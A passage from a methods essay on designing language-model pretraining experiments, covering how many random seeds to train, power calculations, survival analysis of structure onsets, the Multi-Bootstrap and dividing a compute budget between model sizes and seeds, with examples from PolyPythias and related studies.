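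Plans based on small pilots also tend to include too few seeds, because the sample standard deviation is too low on average. Colas and colleagues calculate that it falls short by about 6 percent with five seeds, and that an error of 40 percent is not unusual. In their example, which uses a one-sided test, a team that estimates the spread correctly plans 17 seeds per group, while a team whose estimate is 40 percent too low plans 7. With 7 seeds, the test's power against the real effect would be slightly below 50 percent, instead of 80 percent. Colas and colleagues recommend pilots of at least 20 seeds and a final study somewhat larger than the formula gives. For language models, 20 pilot runs may take more compute than the study itself, so a large released suite is often a more practical source for estimating the spread.

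The pilot should be used to estimate the spread across seeds, but not to choose the size of the shift to detect. Colas and colleagues took both from the same runs. They trained two versions of an algorithm with five seeds each, found a difference in reward of 1,382 that was not significant, and used that difference to calculate that ten seeds would be enough. With ten seeds the difference was significant, but if a pilot happens to show too large a difference, the same calculation will suggest too few seeds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn against calculating power from the observed result of a single experiment and recommend calculating it for a range of plausible effects. For an onset, the designer can ask how large a shift would have to be to matter, for instance whether an induction head that forms 500 steps later would change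 the conclusion.

Too few seeds also distort the results that do reach significance. Suppose the true shift is 3,000 steps, the spread is 3,500 and each group has three seeds. The power is only 13 percent. A result is significant only if the observed difference is unusually large or the observed spread is unusually small, so the significant results in the right direction show an average shift of about 6,600 steps, more than twice the true one. Card and colleagues describe this exaggeration as a general consequence of low power and add that some significant results have the wrong sign. If teams publish only significant shifts, readers will mainly see exaggerated ones.

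### Power by simulation

Real onsets are often skewed, rounded to checkpoints or missing, and no simple formula handles all of this. Card and colleagues propose a simulation that works for almost any design. For a study of onsets, it would go as follows:

1. Draw n dates for the ordinary recipe from the dates in a released suite or a pilot, or from a distribution fitted to them.
2. Draw n dates for the altered recipe in the same way and add the shift the study should detect.
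3. Round every date to the planned checkpoints, and mark dates beyond the end of training as missing.
4. Run the planned test and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

Repeating the procedure for several values of n shows how many seeds are enough. The simulations take minutes on a laptop and inform a decision that may involve weeks of GPU time. But their results depend on the dates used as input, and eight 410M runs are too few to estimate how often a very late date occurs.

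A team can also use real runs to check how often its test gives false positives. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and tested whether the groups differed. Any significant difference was a false positive, because both groups came from the same algorithm. Welch's test gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5 percent of the time. The researchers had earlier found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two groups of five runs that used the same code. A team can divide the ten PolyPythias seeds at one size into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a sound test at the 5 percent level should find a difference in only about six of them.

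### Pairing the runs

So far the two groups have been independent. In a paired design, each altered run has a matching ordinary run, for example one that starts from the same initial weights, and the team analyses the difference within each pair. If both recipes have the same spread, the variance of that difference is

2 × spread² × (1 − correlation)

where the correlation measures how far a seed that forms the structure late under one recipe also forms it late under the other. For the 14M transition and a shift of 3,000 steps, 80 percent power takes 24 pairs if the correlation is 0, 13 if it is 0.5 and 7 if it is 0.8. With no correlation, pairing is slightly worse than two independent groups of 23, because the t-test has fewer values from which to estimate the spread.

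Two runs that share a seed may not be usefully correlated, because a change of recipe can make them diverge. The correlation should be higher if the recipes differ only late in training, since the runs then share most of their history. A designer can estimate the correlation from pilot pairs, but an estimate from three or four pairs is even less reliable than an estimate of the spread.

Baherwani and colleagues compared pairs of models that started from the same random weights. One model in each pair trained on artificial data before ordinary text, while the other trained only on text. The artificial data was either strings of brackets or patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Both kinds made models complete a repeated word earlier in training, even counting the extra training tokens. The effect on continuing a numbered list was inconsistent.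 With four pairs, a sign test cannot reach significance even for the clearer result, and a paired t-test could do so only if the shifts were similar in size.

A claim about which of two structures forms first can be tested with paired data, because both form in the same run. Suppose structure A forms at step 4,000 on average and structure B at step 5,000, each with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps. If slow runs delay both, so that the two onsets have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 671 steps. Six runs are then enough to detect the gap with 80 percent power. Measuring A in some runs and B in others would require 37 runs for each.

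With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, A and B would appear to form at the same checkpoint in many runs, so the team should decide in advance how to count these ties. It should also check the order at several thresholds, since a score of 0.5 for one kind of head may not be equivalent to 0.5 for another.

### Onsets that never arrive

Some seeds finish training without developing the structure. Their onsets are censored, meaning they are known only to come after the last checkpoint, if at all. Averaging only the runs that develop the structure gives an onset that is too early, as with number repetition in the smaller PolyPythias models. Using the last step as the onset for the other runs gives a better average, but it is still too early.

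Medical researchers use survival analysis for the same problem, which they face when a trial ends before every patient has recovered. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs that still lack the structure at each step. At every onset, it multiplies the share by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not form the structure then. Suppose two of ten runs form it at step 20,000, which leaves a share of 0.8. The team then stops two other runs at step 50,000 for lack of compute, and three of the remaining six form the structure at step 80,000. The share falls to 0.8 × 3/6 = 0.4. Discarding the two stopped runs would give 0.375, and counting them as never forming the structure would give 0.5.

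If all runs have the same length, the estimate at each step is the share of runs where the structure hasn't yet appeared. The median onset is then a convenient summary because it doesn't depend on how late the structure would have appeared in the runs that ended without it, but the median exists only if the structure appears in at least half the runs.

The log-rank test compares two groups of runs. At every onset, it calculates how many of the new formations each group should have if the recipe made no difference, and then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. Its power depends on the number of onsets, not the number of runs. For 80 percent power with two equal groups, the study needs in total about

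onsets = 31.4 / (ln r)²

where r is the ratio of the rates at which runs that still lack the structure acquire it. Doubling that rate takes 66 onsets to detect, and raising it fivefold takes 13. If only 60 percent of seeds succeed, 66 onsets require 110 runs.

The formula assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout training. A recipe that forms the structure earlier but in fewer seeds violates this assumption. Its early advantage and late disadvantage can cancel, so the test can miss a real difference. Plotting the two curves and reporting the success probability and the timing separately is more informative in that case.

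### The Multi-Bootstrap

The variance formula for prompts and runs treats each run's prompts as a fresh sample. Most teams use the same prompts for every run, so an unusual set of prompts affects all runs in the same way, and more seeds can't remove that error. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both sources of uncertainty. It starts from a table with one row per test item and one column per seed:

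1. Draw as many seeds as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the score of each drawn seed on the drawn items, and average over the seeds.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times. The variation among the results estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

To compare two recipes, the procedure calculates the difference between them in every repetition. The one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. Within each repetition, both recipes use the same drawn items. They also use the same drawn seeds if the design is paired; otherwise, the procedure draws seeds separately for each recipe.

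Sellam and colleagues demonstrated this with the gender-bias score. They randomly swapped gendered pronouns such as "he" and "she" in the training text to weaken the association between gender and occupation, then trained each of the 25 BERT models on the altered text for another 50,000 steps. The models' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so comparing one original model with one new model could easily have suggested that bias had increased. Comparing each new model with its own original, they found that the score fell by 0.16 on average, from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), while accuracy hardly changed.

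They then trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning. These averaged 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models that switched to it late. The unpaired analysis gave p = 0.13. Redrawing only the seeds, with the test's 60 occupations kept fixed, gave p = 0.005, and redrawing only the occupations gave p = 0.053.

If the bootstrap results are roughly normal, these p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.027 from the seeds and 0.041 from the occupations. Doubling the number of seeds would therefore reduce the total uncertainty by only about a tenth, and adding occupations would help more. An onset study with only a handful of prompts can have the same weakness, even with many seeds.

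The method fits onsets best if each cell of the table contains the date for one prompt in one run. Sellam and colleagues prove that, with enough seeds and items, it works for scores that are averages over items, which includes an average of dates. The proof doesn't cover a date found by applying a threshold to a score averaged over all prompts, because a slight change in the average can make that date jump. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for many scores that are not averages, and their own bias score, which is a correlation, relies on that conjecture.

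The proof is also of little use for small numbers of seeds. If three pairs of runs all shift in the same direction, redrawing the seeds can never produce an average shift in the opposite direction, so the p-value from seeds alone is zero. Yet three pairs would all shift in that direction by chance one time in eight. For the average of normally distributed dates, a simple bootstrap interval is about 63 percent as wide as the correct t-interval with five seeds, 82 percent with ten and 93 percent with 25. Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 samples. The 25 MultiBERTs meet that standard, but PolyPythias has only ten seeds per size, so a t-test on one average date per run is safer for PolyPythias.

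## Dividing a fixed budget between model size and seeds

The seed counts calculated so far each apply to one model size, and a team also has to choose that size. A team testing a claim about 70M models needs to train 70M models. The choice is harder when the claim is about a large model that the team has enough compute to train only once, because the same compute could train many smaller models.

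### Bias against variance

Suppose a team wants to know the average onset of a structure in large models. It could train n small models and use their average onset as the estimate. Chance differences between the small runs add an error that shrinks as n grows. Small models may also form the structure earlier or later than large ones on average. This difference is the bias, and more seeds don't reduce it. The expected squared errors are

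n small runs: bias² + (small-model variance)/n

one large run: large-model variance

The large run is therefore the better choice when

bias² > large-model variance − (small-model variance)/n

Sixteen 410M runs take slightly less compute than one 6.9B run. If the between-seed spread is 1,000 steps at both sizes, the large run has the smaller expected error once the small models' bias exceeds 968 steps. With 160 small runs, that threshold would rise only to 997 steps, so beyond the first dozen seeds the comparison depends almost entirely on the bias. If the small models' spread were 5,000 steps and the large model's were still 1,000, the average of sixteen small runs would have a larger expected error than the single large run even with no bias.

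The same inequality applies if the team wants to predict the onset in the next large run, since that run's variation adds equally to both errors. But if the claim concerns a particular large model, the team has to examine that model, and there is no between-seed error to reduce.

For an intervention, the bias is the difference between the shift in small models and the shift in large ones. Small models could form a structure 10,000 steps later than large ones, and the shift measured in them could still be right, because the delay affects altered and ordinary runs equally and cancels. Two 6.9B runs, one altered and one ordinary, take about as much compute as 16 altered and 16 ordinary runs at 410M. If the spread across seeds is again 1,000 steps in every group, the small runs give the better estimate unless the shifts at the two sizes differ by more than about 1,370 steps.

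### Why one size can't reveal the bias

The bias is the difference between two averages, and runs at a single size estimate only one of them. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, show how badly a precise small-model result can mislead. They asked how many times a model should go through 100 million tokens of scarce text when general text always makes up a fifth of the total. They trained a separate model to completion for each number of repetitions and compared final losses.

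On a collection of mathematical text, 50M models had a lower loss with 16 repetitions than with 8. At 80M, the loss was 0.104 nats lower with 8 repetitions than with 16. At 520M, it was 0.524 nats lower with 8 repetitions across six pairs of runs, and 0.509 nats lower in a second experiment with six new seeds. At that size, 8 repetitions gave the lower loss in all twelve pairs. A hundred more seeds at 50M would have measured the advantage of 16 repetitions more precisely, but would not have shown how that advantage changes with model size.

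*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) separates the two kinds of error by comparing networks of different widths. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes the variation due to their initial weights, but the averaged networks still perform worse than one wide network. The paper calls this "the bias of narrower width". Wide networks have nearly identical loss curves early in training, but on harder tasks such as language modelling, differences between widths grow as training continues. Small models should therefore be better substitutes for large ones when studying structures that form early.

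Width can also bias timing. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) trained eight image classifiers at each of several widths. Wider networks learned faster, even after averaging over the eight. In theory, the leading correction to the averaged network's learning speed is proportional to 1/width. If formation times followed the same pattern, a structure that formed at step 6,000 with width 512 and at step 5,000 with width 1,024 would form at about step 4,500 with width 2,048.

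That extrapolation removes the bias if the pattern is right, but it increases the variance. The estimate is 1.5 times the average at the middle width minus 0.5 times the average at the smallest, so its variance is 2.5 times that of a single width's average. Ten runs at each width would still give a more precise estimate than one run at width 2,048. The pattern may be wrong, though. In the image experiments, the 1/width correction fitted well with a small training set but less well with more data. Larger language models also usually have more heads and layers, as well as greater width.

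### What an answer costs at each size

We can convert the seed counts from the previous section into compute. All Pythia models train on the same number of tokens, so by the 6ND rule the compute for a run is proportional to the model's number of parameters. We measure it in million-parameter-runs, where one unit is the compute that one million parameters take over a full run. A 410M run takes 410 units and a 6.9B run takes 6,900.

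The table lists the budget needed for a two-group study that can detect a 3,000-step shift in the second transition of the training maps. The spreads come from van der Wal and colleagues.

| Model size | Between-seed spread (steps) | Price of both groups, simple formula | Price of both groups, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,500 | 620 | 640 |
| 31M | 2,600 | 740 | 810 |
| 70M | 3,100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
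| 160M | 800 | 640 | 960 |
| 410M | 24,100 | over 800,000 | over 800,000 |

At 160M, the simple formula gives only two runs per group, which is too few for the test, so a realistic budget is 960. A 70M run uses less than half as much compute as a 160M run, but the 70M study needs 2.6 times as much in total. The compute a study needs is proportional to the compute per run times the square of the spread, and the 70M runs have nearly four times the spread.

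The model size that needs the least compute also depends on the shift. For a shift of 1,000 steps, the simple formula gives 5,400 units of compute at 14M and 3,500 at 160M, so the larger model needs less. If the intervention instead delays every onset by a tenth, the shift is 3,800 steps at 14M but only 1,800 at 160M, and the 14M study needs much less compute, about 390 units against 1,280. A designer should therefore decide whether to expect a fixed or proportional delay before comparing model sizes.

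The four studies up to 160M would together take 4,900 units, or 71 percent as much as one 6.9B run. The figure for 410M is too unreliable for planning a real budget, because a single late run may have produced most of the spread at that size.

### Comparing two sizes

Showing that larger models form a structure earlier requires runs at two or more sizes. Giving each size the same number of seeds is simple but usually wasteful, because another small run takes much less compute than another large one.

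The best division follows from the variance of the result. Most comparisons between sizes are weighted sums of average onsets. A simple difference has weights of +1 and −1. To test whether the trend bends at the middle of three evenly spaced sizes, a team would add the averages at the two ends and subtract twice the middle one, so the middle size has a weight of −2. The variance of such a sum is

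variance = sum over sizes of weight² × spread²/n

One more run at a given size lowers this by approximately weight² × spread²/n². Dividing by the cost of the run gives the reduction per unit of compute. At the best allocation, this has to be the same for every size, because otherwise the team could do better by moving compute from one size to another. Solving for n gives

n is proportional to |weight| × spread / √(cost per run)

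Ten seeds each at 14M and 410M use 4,240 units. If both sizes have the same spread, the rule gives √(410/14), or 5.4, small runs for every large one. The same budget then covers about 47 runs at 14M and 8.7 at 410M, which reduces the variance of the difference by about a third. In whole runs, 39 small and 9 large fit within the budget and do almost as well. Getting the same precision with equal numbers would take nearly 15 seeds at each size.

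The gain depends on the spreads being equal at the two sizes. With the spreads in the table, 3,500 steps at 14M and 24,100 at 410M, the rule gives about 8 small runs and 10 large ones, which is hardly better than ten of each. A team that doesn't know the spreads could estimate them from five seeds at each size, then divide the remaining budget. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, so an extreme split would be unwise even if the rule gives one.

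The gap in compute between large and small runs widens if larger models also train on more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) increases tokens in proportion to parameters, which makes the compute for a run proportional to the square of the model's size. In that setup, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134M or 1,024 at 34M. On such a schedule, a 410M run uses as much compute as about 860 runs at 14M, and the rule gives 29 small runs per large one. But a 14M model would then train on very little text, and many structures might not have time to form.

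### A trend across many sizes

With more than two sizes, a team can fit a straight line to the onsets against the logarithm of the model size. If x is the log size of each run and the spread is the same everywhere, the variance of the fitted slope is

slope variance = spread² / Σ(x − average x)²

Runs far from the average model size do the most to reduce the variance of the estimated slope. For a given number of runs, the slope estimate is most precise when half use the smallest model and half use the largest. With ten runs, this split gives a slope variance 59 percent lower than evenly spaced sizes do. But a straight line can always pass through the average results at two sizes, so this design can't show whether the trend is straight.

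Each size may also depart from the line for reasons that all its seeds share, such as a learning rate that suits one size better than another. More seeds at the same size don't reduce this departure. The table compares five designs that each use about 4,200 units, with a between-seed spread of 1,000 steps. It gives the standard error of the estimated change in onset from 14M to 410M, first with every size exactly on the line and then with sizes departing from it by a standard deviation of 1,000 steps.

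| Design | Standard error, sizes on the line | Standard error, sizes off the line |
|---|---|---|
| 35 evenly spaced sizes, one run each | 570 steps | 800 steps |
| Five PolyPythias sizes, six seeds each | 520 steps | 1,370 steps |
| Ten seeds each at 14M and 410M | 450 steps | 1,480 steps |
| 39 seeds at 14M, 9 at 410M | 370 steps | 1,460 steps |
| 28 seeds at 14M, 8 at 70M, 8 at 410M | 390 steps | 1,510 steps |

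If every size falls on the trend line, running several seeds at the smallest and largest sizes works best, and adding a middle size to check for a bend reduces precision only slightly. If some sizes depart from the line, running many sizes once each is much better. However, with one run per size, a real departure from the trend looks the same as an unlucky seed, and the two can be distinguished only by repeating seeds.

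### What scaling-law research recommends

Researchers who predict the final loss of large models face a similar choice. They fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size and training tokens, to smaller models and extrapolate it. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) fine-tuned models of several sizes, with five seeds per size, and fitted lines to the results. They used the lines to predict which of two pretraining methods would do better in a model with about 14 times as many parameters as the largest of these. The prediction was correct on seven of nine tasks, including all four where the line fitted the small models closely. Ivgi and colleagues estimate that the small runs took between a fifth and two fifths of the larger model's compute.

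Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) examined the choice of models more systematically in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each predicting the loss of the largest model in a family from smaller ones. Models close in size to the target usually gave better predictions. But losses varied by up to about 4 percent between initialisations, and adding a single anomalous model, such as the 2.8B Pythia model, could make predictions worse. Several small models therefore sometimes predicted the target better than one large model.

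Still, they call training every model several times "wasteful" and advise training more models of different sizes, each with its own seed. They consider five models a safe number. The table above shows when this advice is sound. Training a model at a new size averages out both chance differences between seeds and departures from the trend, while repeating an old size with a new seed averages out only the seed differences.

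Their advice applies to predicting an average trend in loss, though. Five models of five sizes can't support a claim that a structure forms in most seeds, or that onsets at 410M fall into two groups. Loss also changes smoothly with size for most model families, whereas the average transition steps in PolyPythias follow no consistent trend.

Choshen and colleagues left open how far apart the model sizes should be. Later work has mostly treated dividing the budget as an optimisation problem. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses runs one at a time, based on the compute they need and what remains uncertain about the target size. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) gives less compute to models that are unlikely to affect the final law.

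Lourie and colleagues argue for using a few widely separated sizes. They also derive a way to minimise the error at the target size within a fixed budget, but they have not yet carried it out. It assigns many runs to the smallest size and few to the largest, and it allows larger errors near the middle of the range, where they affect the extrapolation least. This resembles the allocation rule for seeds, but their runs differ in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they look for the best run at each size, not the average. Their run counts therefore don't carry over to seeds.

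They also fitted the same law to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4M, 8M, 17M and 34M parameters. The fits agreed near these sizes but diverged widely at larger ones, because extrapolation quickly magnifies small errors.

Wang and Kanamori ran the closest test of one size against several. On medical and legal text, they used the trend across 35M, 50M and 80M models, with three seeds per setting, to choose three of seven repetition counts for a 520M model. They compared this with keeping the three best counts at 80M. The list based on the trend contained the best count at 520M for both kinds of text, while the best option on the 80M list was worse by 0.21 nats on medical text and 0.66 on legal text. The trend required runs at two additional sizes, so the two methods used different amounts of compute. No one seems to have compared repeated seeds with varied sizes at equal compute,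 with onsets as the outcome.

### The case for scale

Some structures don't exist in small models. The effect of term frequency on arithmetic, for example, appeared only in Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters and up. Ivgi and colleagues report that only models with at least four layers did significantly better than chance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Even here, locating the threshold takes several seeds at each small size, because a structure missing from one small model might need a larger model or might form in, say, a fifth of small ones.

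Small models can also get worse late in training, as the PolyPythias models below 410M did after about step 10,000. A structure that forms or disappears during this decline may do so because the model is too small for its training schedule, so the result may not apply to larger models. This is less of a concern for early structures, because induction heads form well before step 10,000 and agreement in the comparison of widths was also closest early in training. A team studying early structures could use small models and ignore the later decline.

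Supporters of scale can also point out that many average scores barely vary between seeds. For such a score, a second large run adds little information, and the compute is better used on a larger model or a new recipe. But an average can be stable even when individual skills vary between seeds, so the argument holds only for measures already found to be stable at a similar size and with a similar recipe.

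### The case for seeds

Without several seeds, a team can't tell whether a difference between two sizes is larger than the difference between two runs.

More seeds make a result more precise at the size tested, but they don't show whether it holds at the size of interest. All twelve pairs at 520M contradict the 50M result, and the 50M models would still have favoured 16 repetitions no matter how many seeds were run. How often small models give the wrong answer depends on the question. *DataDecide* (Smith, Koh, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 training corpora and found that the ranking at a single small size, such as 150M, correctly predicted about 80 percent of pairwise comparisons at 1B.

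Some of the remaining 20 percent may not be real reversals. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings change with size more often when scores are close together or noisy. Two corpora of nearly equal quality could swap places between any two sets of runs, even at the same size. More seeds would reduce these chance swaps but not the real reversals. A team needs several seeds at both sizes to distinguish the two.

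Small models also need more careful tuning, which uses up some of the compute they save. Lourie and colleagues tried random hyperparameters and found that 7.9 percent of settings came close to the best loss at 4M parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134M. They couldn't fit a reliable scaling law with 16 settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Ivgi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. When they used settings meant for a larger model at every size, the small models did worse than they should have, and the estimated benefit of size on a reading test rose by about a third.

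The same error could affect onsets. If every 14M run uses a poor learning rate, all of them may form a structure late, and the delay will look like an effect of size. Adding seeds would make the mistaken result look more certain. A few trial runs with different learning rates at each size take little compute and help guard against this.

### A mixed design

Most claims about large models require both large models and multiple seeds, and a mixed design can provide both. A team trains many small models and fewer medium ones, uses them to predict what a large model will do, and then trains one or two large models to test the prediction.

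Wang and Kanamori followed this order for repetition counts. They fixed their lists of three candidates before training at 520M, then trained models at all seven counts, with seven seeds each, to check the lists. A team that trusted the method could have trained models at only the three candidate counts and saved 66 percent of the compute, even after counting the compute for the small runs.

Their results are also a reason to predict an onset as a range rather than a single value. At 200M, their simplest formula predicted the best number of repetitions correctly for one of two kinds of text, medical and legal, and came close for the other. But when they applied it to mathematical text at 520M, it predicted 4 repetitions, although 8 was clearly better.

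The following design costs 6,790 units, slightly less than either one 6.9B run or the fifty runs of PolyPythias.

| Model size | Runs | Price | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 30 | 420 | Success probability and the shape of the distribution |
| 70M | 10 | 700 | Whether the trend bends |
| 410M | 7 | 2,870 | The upper end of the trend, and outliers |
| 2.8B | 1 | 2,800 | Test of the prediction |

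The team should train the small models first and plot their onsets. If the average onsets lie near a straight line and the between-seed spread is 1,000 steps at every size, the 95 percent range for the onset of one new 2.8B run is the predicted step plus or minus 2,300. Most of that uncertainty comes from the large run's own seed, so adding many small runs would hardly narrow it. One 2.8B run has an 80 percent chance of revealing a departure from the trend only if the departure is at least about 3,300 steps.

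With the same budget, the team could train two 1.4B models. Their average would have a range of plus or minus 1,700 steps, and comparing them would give some indication of an outlier. However, the test would extend to only 3.4 times the largest size in the trend, compared with 6.8 times for the 2.8B run. Two runs are better if the main worry is an unusual seed, and one larger run is better if the structure might change above 1.4B.

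Before the large run starts, the team should write down the onset criterion, the checkpoints it will use, the predicted range and what it will conclude if the onset falls outside that range. Otherwise it could adjust the threshold until the large model fits the trend. An onset outside the range could mean the trend fails at large sizes, but it could also come from an outlier run or a spread across seeds that increases with size. A loss spike would suggest an outlier, but a second large run would be the best check.

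If the small models' results don't follow a clear trend, the team can still make a simpler prediction. It might predict that structure A will form before structure B, as it did in every small run, or just that A will form at all. If A formed in all 47 of the smaller runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 6 percent. A single large run in which A didn't form would then be strong evidence that size matters.

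## Getting more runs from the same budget

The designs in the previous section assume that a team trains every run from scratch to the last step. A team can often get more seeds from the same budget by skipping part of that training, but the results then support fewer claims.

### Stopping runs early

Van der Wal and colleagues, drawing on work by Tigges and colleagues, report that several circuit components form in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000 of 143,000. These include induction heads, name-mover heads and successor heads, which continue sequences such as the days of the week. A run that stops at step 5,000 uses 3.5 percent of the compute of a full run, so a team could do 28 short runs with the compute for one full run. The PolyPythias models start to learn grammatical gender agreement even earlier, between steps 100 and 1,000, so a team studying only that skill could stop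 at step 1,000.

Short runs also make large models feasible. A 6.9B run that stops at step 5,000 takes about 240 million-parameter-runs (the unit of the previous section), which is less than a full 410M run. Ten such runs with different seeds would take 35 percent as much compute as one full 6.9B run. A team studying a structure that forms early may therefore be able to use both a large model and many seeds.

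A short run should follow the first 5,000 steps of the full learning-rate schedule. After the warm-up, Pythia's learning rate falls slowly along a cosine curve, so at step 5,000 it is still above 99 percent of its peak. If a team instead shortens the schedule to 5,000 steps, the whole decline happens while the heads are forming, and the learning rate is halfway down by step 3,500. The onsets in such a run may therefore not match those of full runs.

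Stopping runs early causes a subtler error when structures form late. Suppose that onsets are normally distributed around step 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, and that every run stops at step 5,000. A quarter of the runs will still lack the structure, and the rest will have an average onset of about 3,360. If an intervention delays every onset by 1,000 steps, half of the altered runs will form the structure before they stop, with an average onset of about 3,800. Comparing these averages gives a delay of 440 steps, less than half the true one. Survival methods correct for the runs with no observed onset, but they can't show whether those runs would have formed the structure at step 6,000 or never.

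Short runs also miss later changes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, successor heads eventually weaken although the models keep performing the task those heads support, and the members of a circuit can change substantially late in training. Short runs also can't identify outliers like the two at 410M, because predicting final accuracy took most of a full run.

A team can reduce this risk by continuing some of the runs. The compute for two full runs is enough to train 29 runs to step 5,000 and continue one of them to the end. The team should pick that run at random. It also has to save the optimiser state along with the weights, because training can't resume properly from the weights alone.

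A shortened run should stop some margin after the event being studied. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes six runs of a 160M-parameter Pythia variant, each lasting 4,000 steps at half a million tokens per step. Together they use about 4 percent as many tokens as one full Pythia run. But each ends at about 2 billion tokens, just where induction heads begin to form in Pythia, so runs of this length would be a poor choice for measuring when those heads form.

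### Reusing released suites

A team that uses a released suite needs compute only for the analysis. Running a million tokens of test text through all 7,700 PolyPythias checkpoints takes about 0.02 percent of the compute used to train them. Heavier analyses can take far more. *Signal and Noise*, from the Allen Institute for AI, used 23,000 GPU-hours to train twenty 1B models and 94,000 to evaluate those and several hundred others.

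Selecting only a few checkpoints from each run at first can limit the work. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* uses 20 checkpoints from each of its fifty runs, 1,000 in total. From step 1,000 on, the step number roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so this first pass would place an onset near step 5,000 only somewhere between steps 4,000 and 8,000. Evaluating the other checkpoints in that interval narrows the range to 1,000 steps.

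Analysis of saved checkpoints cannot recover the changes that happened between them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each training example moves a model's weights towards their final values, treating every example between two checkpoints as if the model had read it at the earlier one. In a 70M model, these estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000, but at only 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The released checkpoints are therefore a poorer record of early training, when many circuits form.

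The available model sizes also limit which questions the suite can answer. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the 31M and 70M models both have six layers with eight heads each, so a difference between them suggests an effect of width. Between 70M and 160M, the width, the number of layers and the number of heads all change, so the suite can't show which of them causes a difference.

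EleutherAI has published the files needed to reconstruct the text order for each of the suite's ten seeds, a record that many new experiments lack. A researcher can use them to look up what a model was trained on just before an onset and check whether other seeds were trained on similar text before theirs.

Many teams use the same ten seeds per size, so several studies that agree may all have analysed one unusual sample. Within a single study, a researcher who searches the runs for patterns should set some seeds aside to test them. For example, five seeds are enough to suggest that one structure forms before another, and the other five are just enough to check that order with a sign test.

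### Changing only the initial weights or only the data order

Van der Wal and colleagues provide six extra 160M runs meant to vary only the initial weights or only the text order. Researchers could use these runs to check, for instance, whether the same heads become induction heads when models start from the same weights but train on the text in a different order.

The three weight-only runs need checking before they are used. EleutherAI's model card describes them as having new initial weights and the original data order. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that they have the same initial weights and data order as the original 160M model, and calls them "a perturbed reproduction" of it. Comparing the checkpoints from step 0 would show within minutes whether the initial weights differ. If they are identical, the runs can't show the effect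 of initialisation, though they may show how far small disturbances such as hardware-level randomness make training diverge.

Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. They trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical size of the increase among those students.

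| What the Pythia teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing the data order. But the row for data order is based on only two additional pretrained models, even though Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students from them. In another family, OLMo, 48 percent of students exceeded every control when the two models shared only their training corpus, compared with 37 percent when they shared only their initial weights. The relative importance of weights and data may therefore depend on the model family, or on whether the data differ in order or in content. These experiments did not measure when a structure forms.

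In their main results, Nishida and colleagues found that literary text does more to move a model towards its final weights early in training, and scientific and technical text does more later. They used all six runs to test this pattern, and it broadly held in both sets. There were signs that the data order adds somewhat more variation than the initial weights, but that comparison is doubtful if the weight-only runs turn out to have the original weights.

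Three runs of each kind are also too few to rank the two sources of variation. Including the original run in each group brings the size to four. With two independent groups of four, one standard deviation must be about 3.9 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. With ten runs per group, a ratio of about 2 is enough. The twenty 1B models from *Signal and Noise* form two groups of ten, one varying only in initial weights and the other only in data order. The release includes evaluation results for 3,200 intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can compare the spread of benchmark scores in the two groups without running a model.

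### Reinitialising part of a trained model

A team can also give part of a trained model new random weights and train it further, as Zhao and colleagues did with two Qwen2.5 models. This allows dozens of runs at sizes where the team could not pretrain even one model.

However, the copies all inherit the same lower layers. Reinitialising each of the ten 410M PolyPythias models eight times would give eighty runs from ten starting points and show whether results vary more between the original models or between copies of the same one. If most of the variation is between the original models, eighty copies of any one model would greatly understate it.

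### Fluctuations within one run

Benchmark scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. On the science test ARC-Challenge, accuracy ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the final 30 checkpoints of a 1B model's training. Measuring these fluctuations requires no extra training, so it would be convenient if they could replace the spread between seeds.

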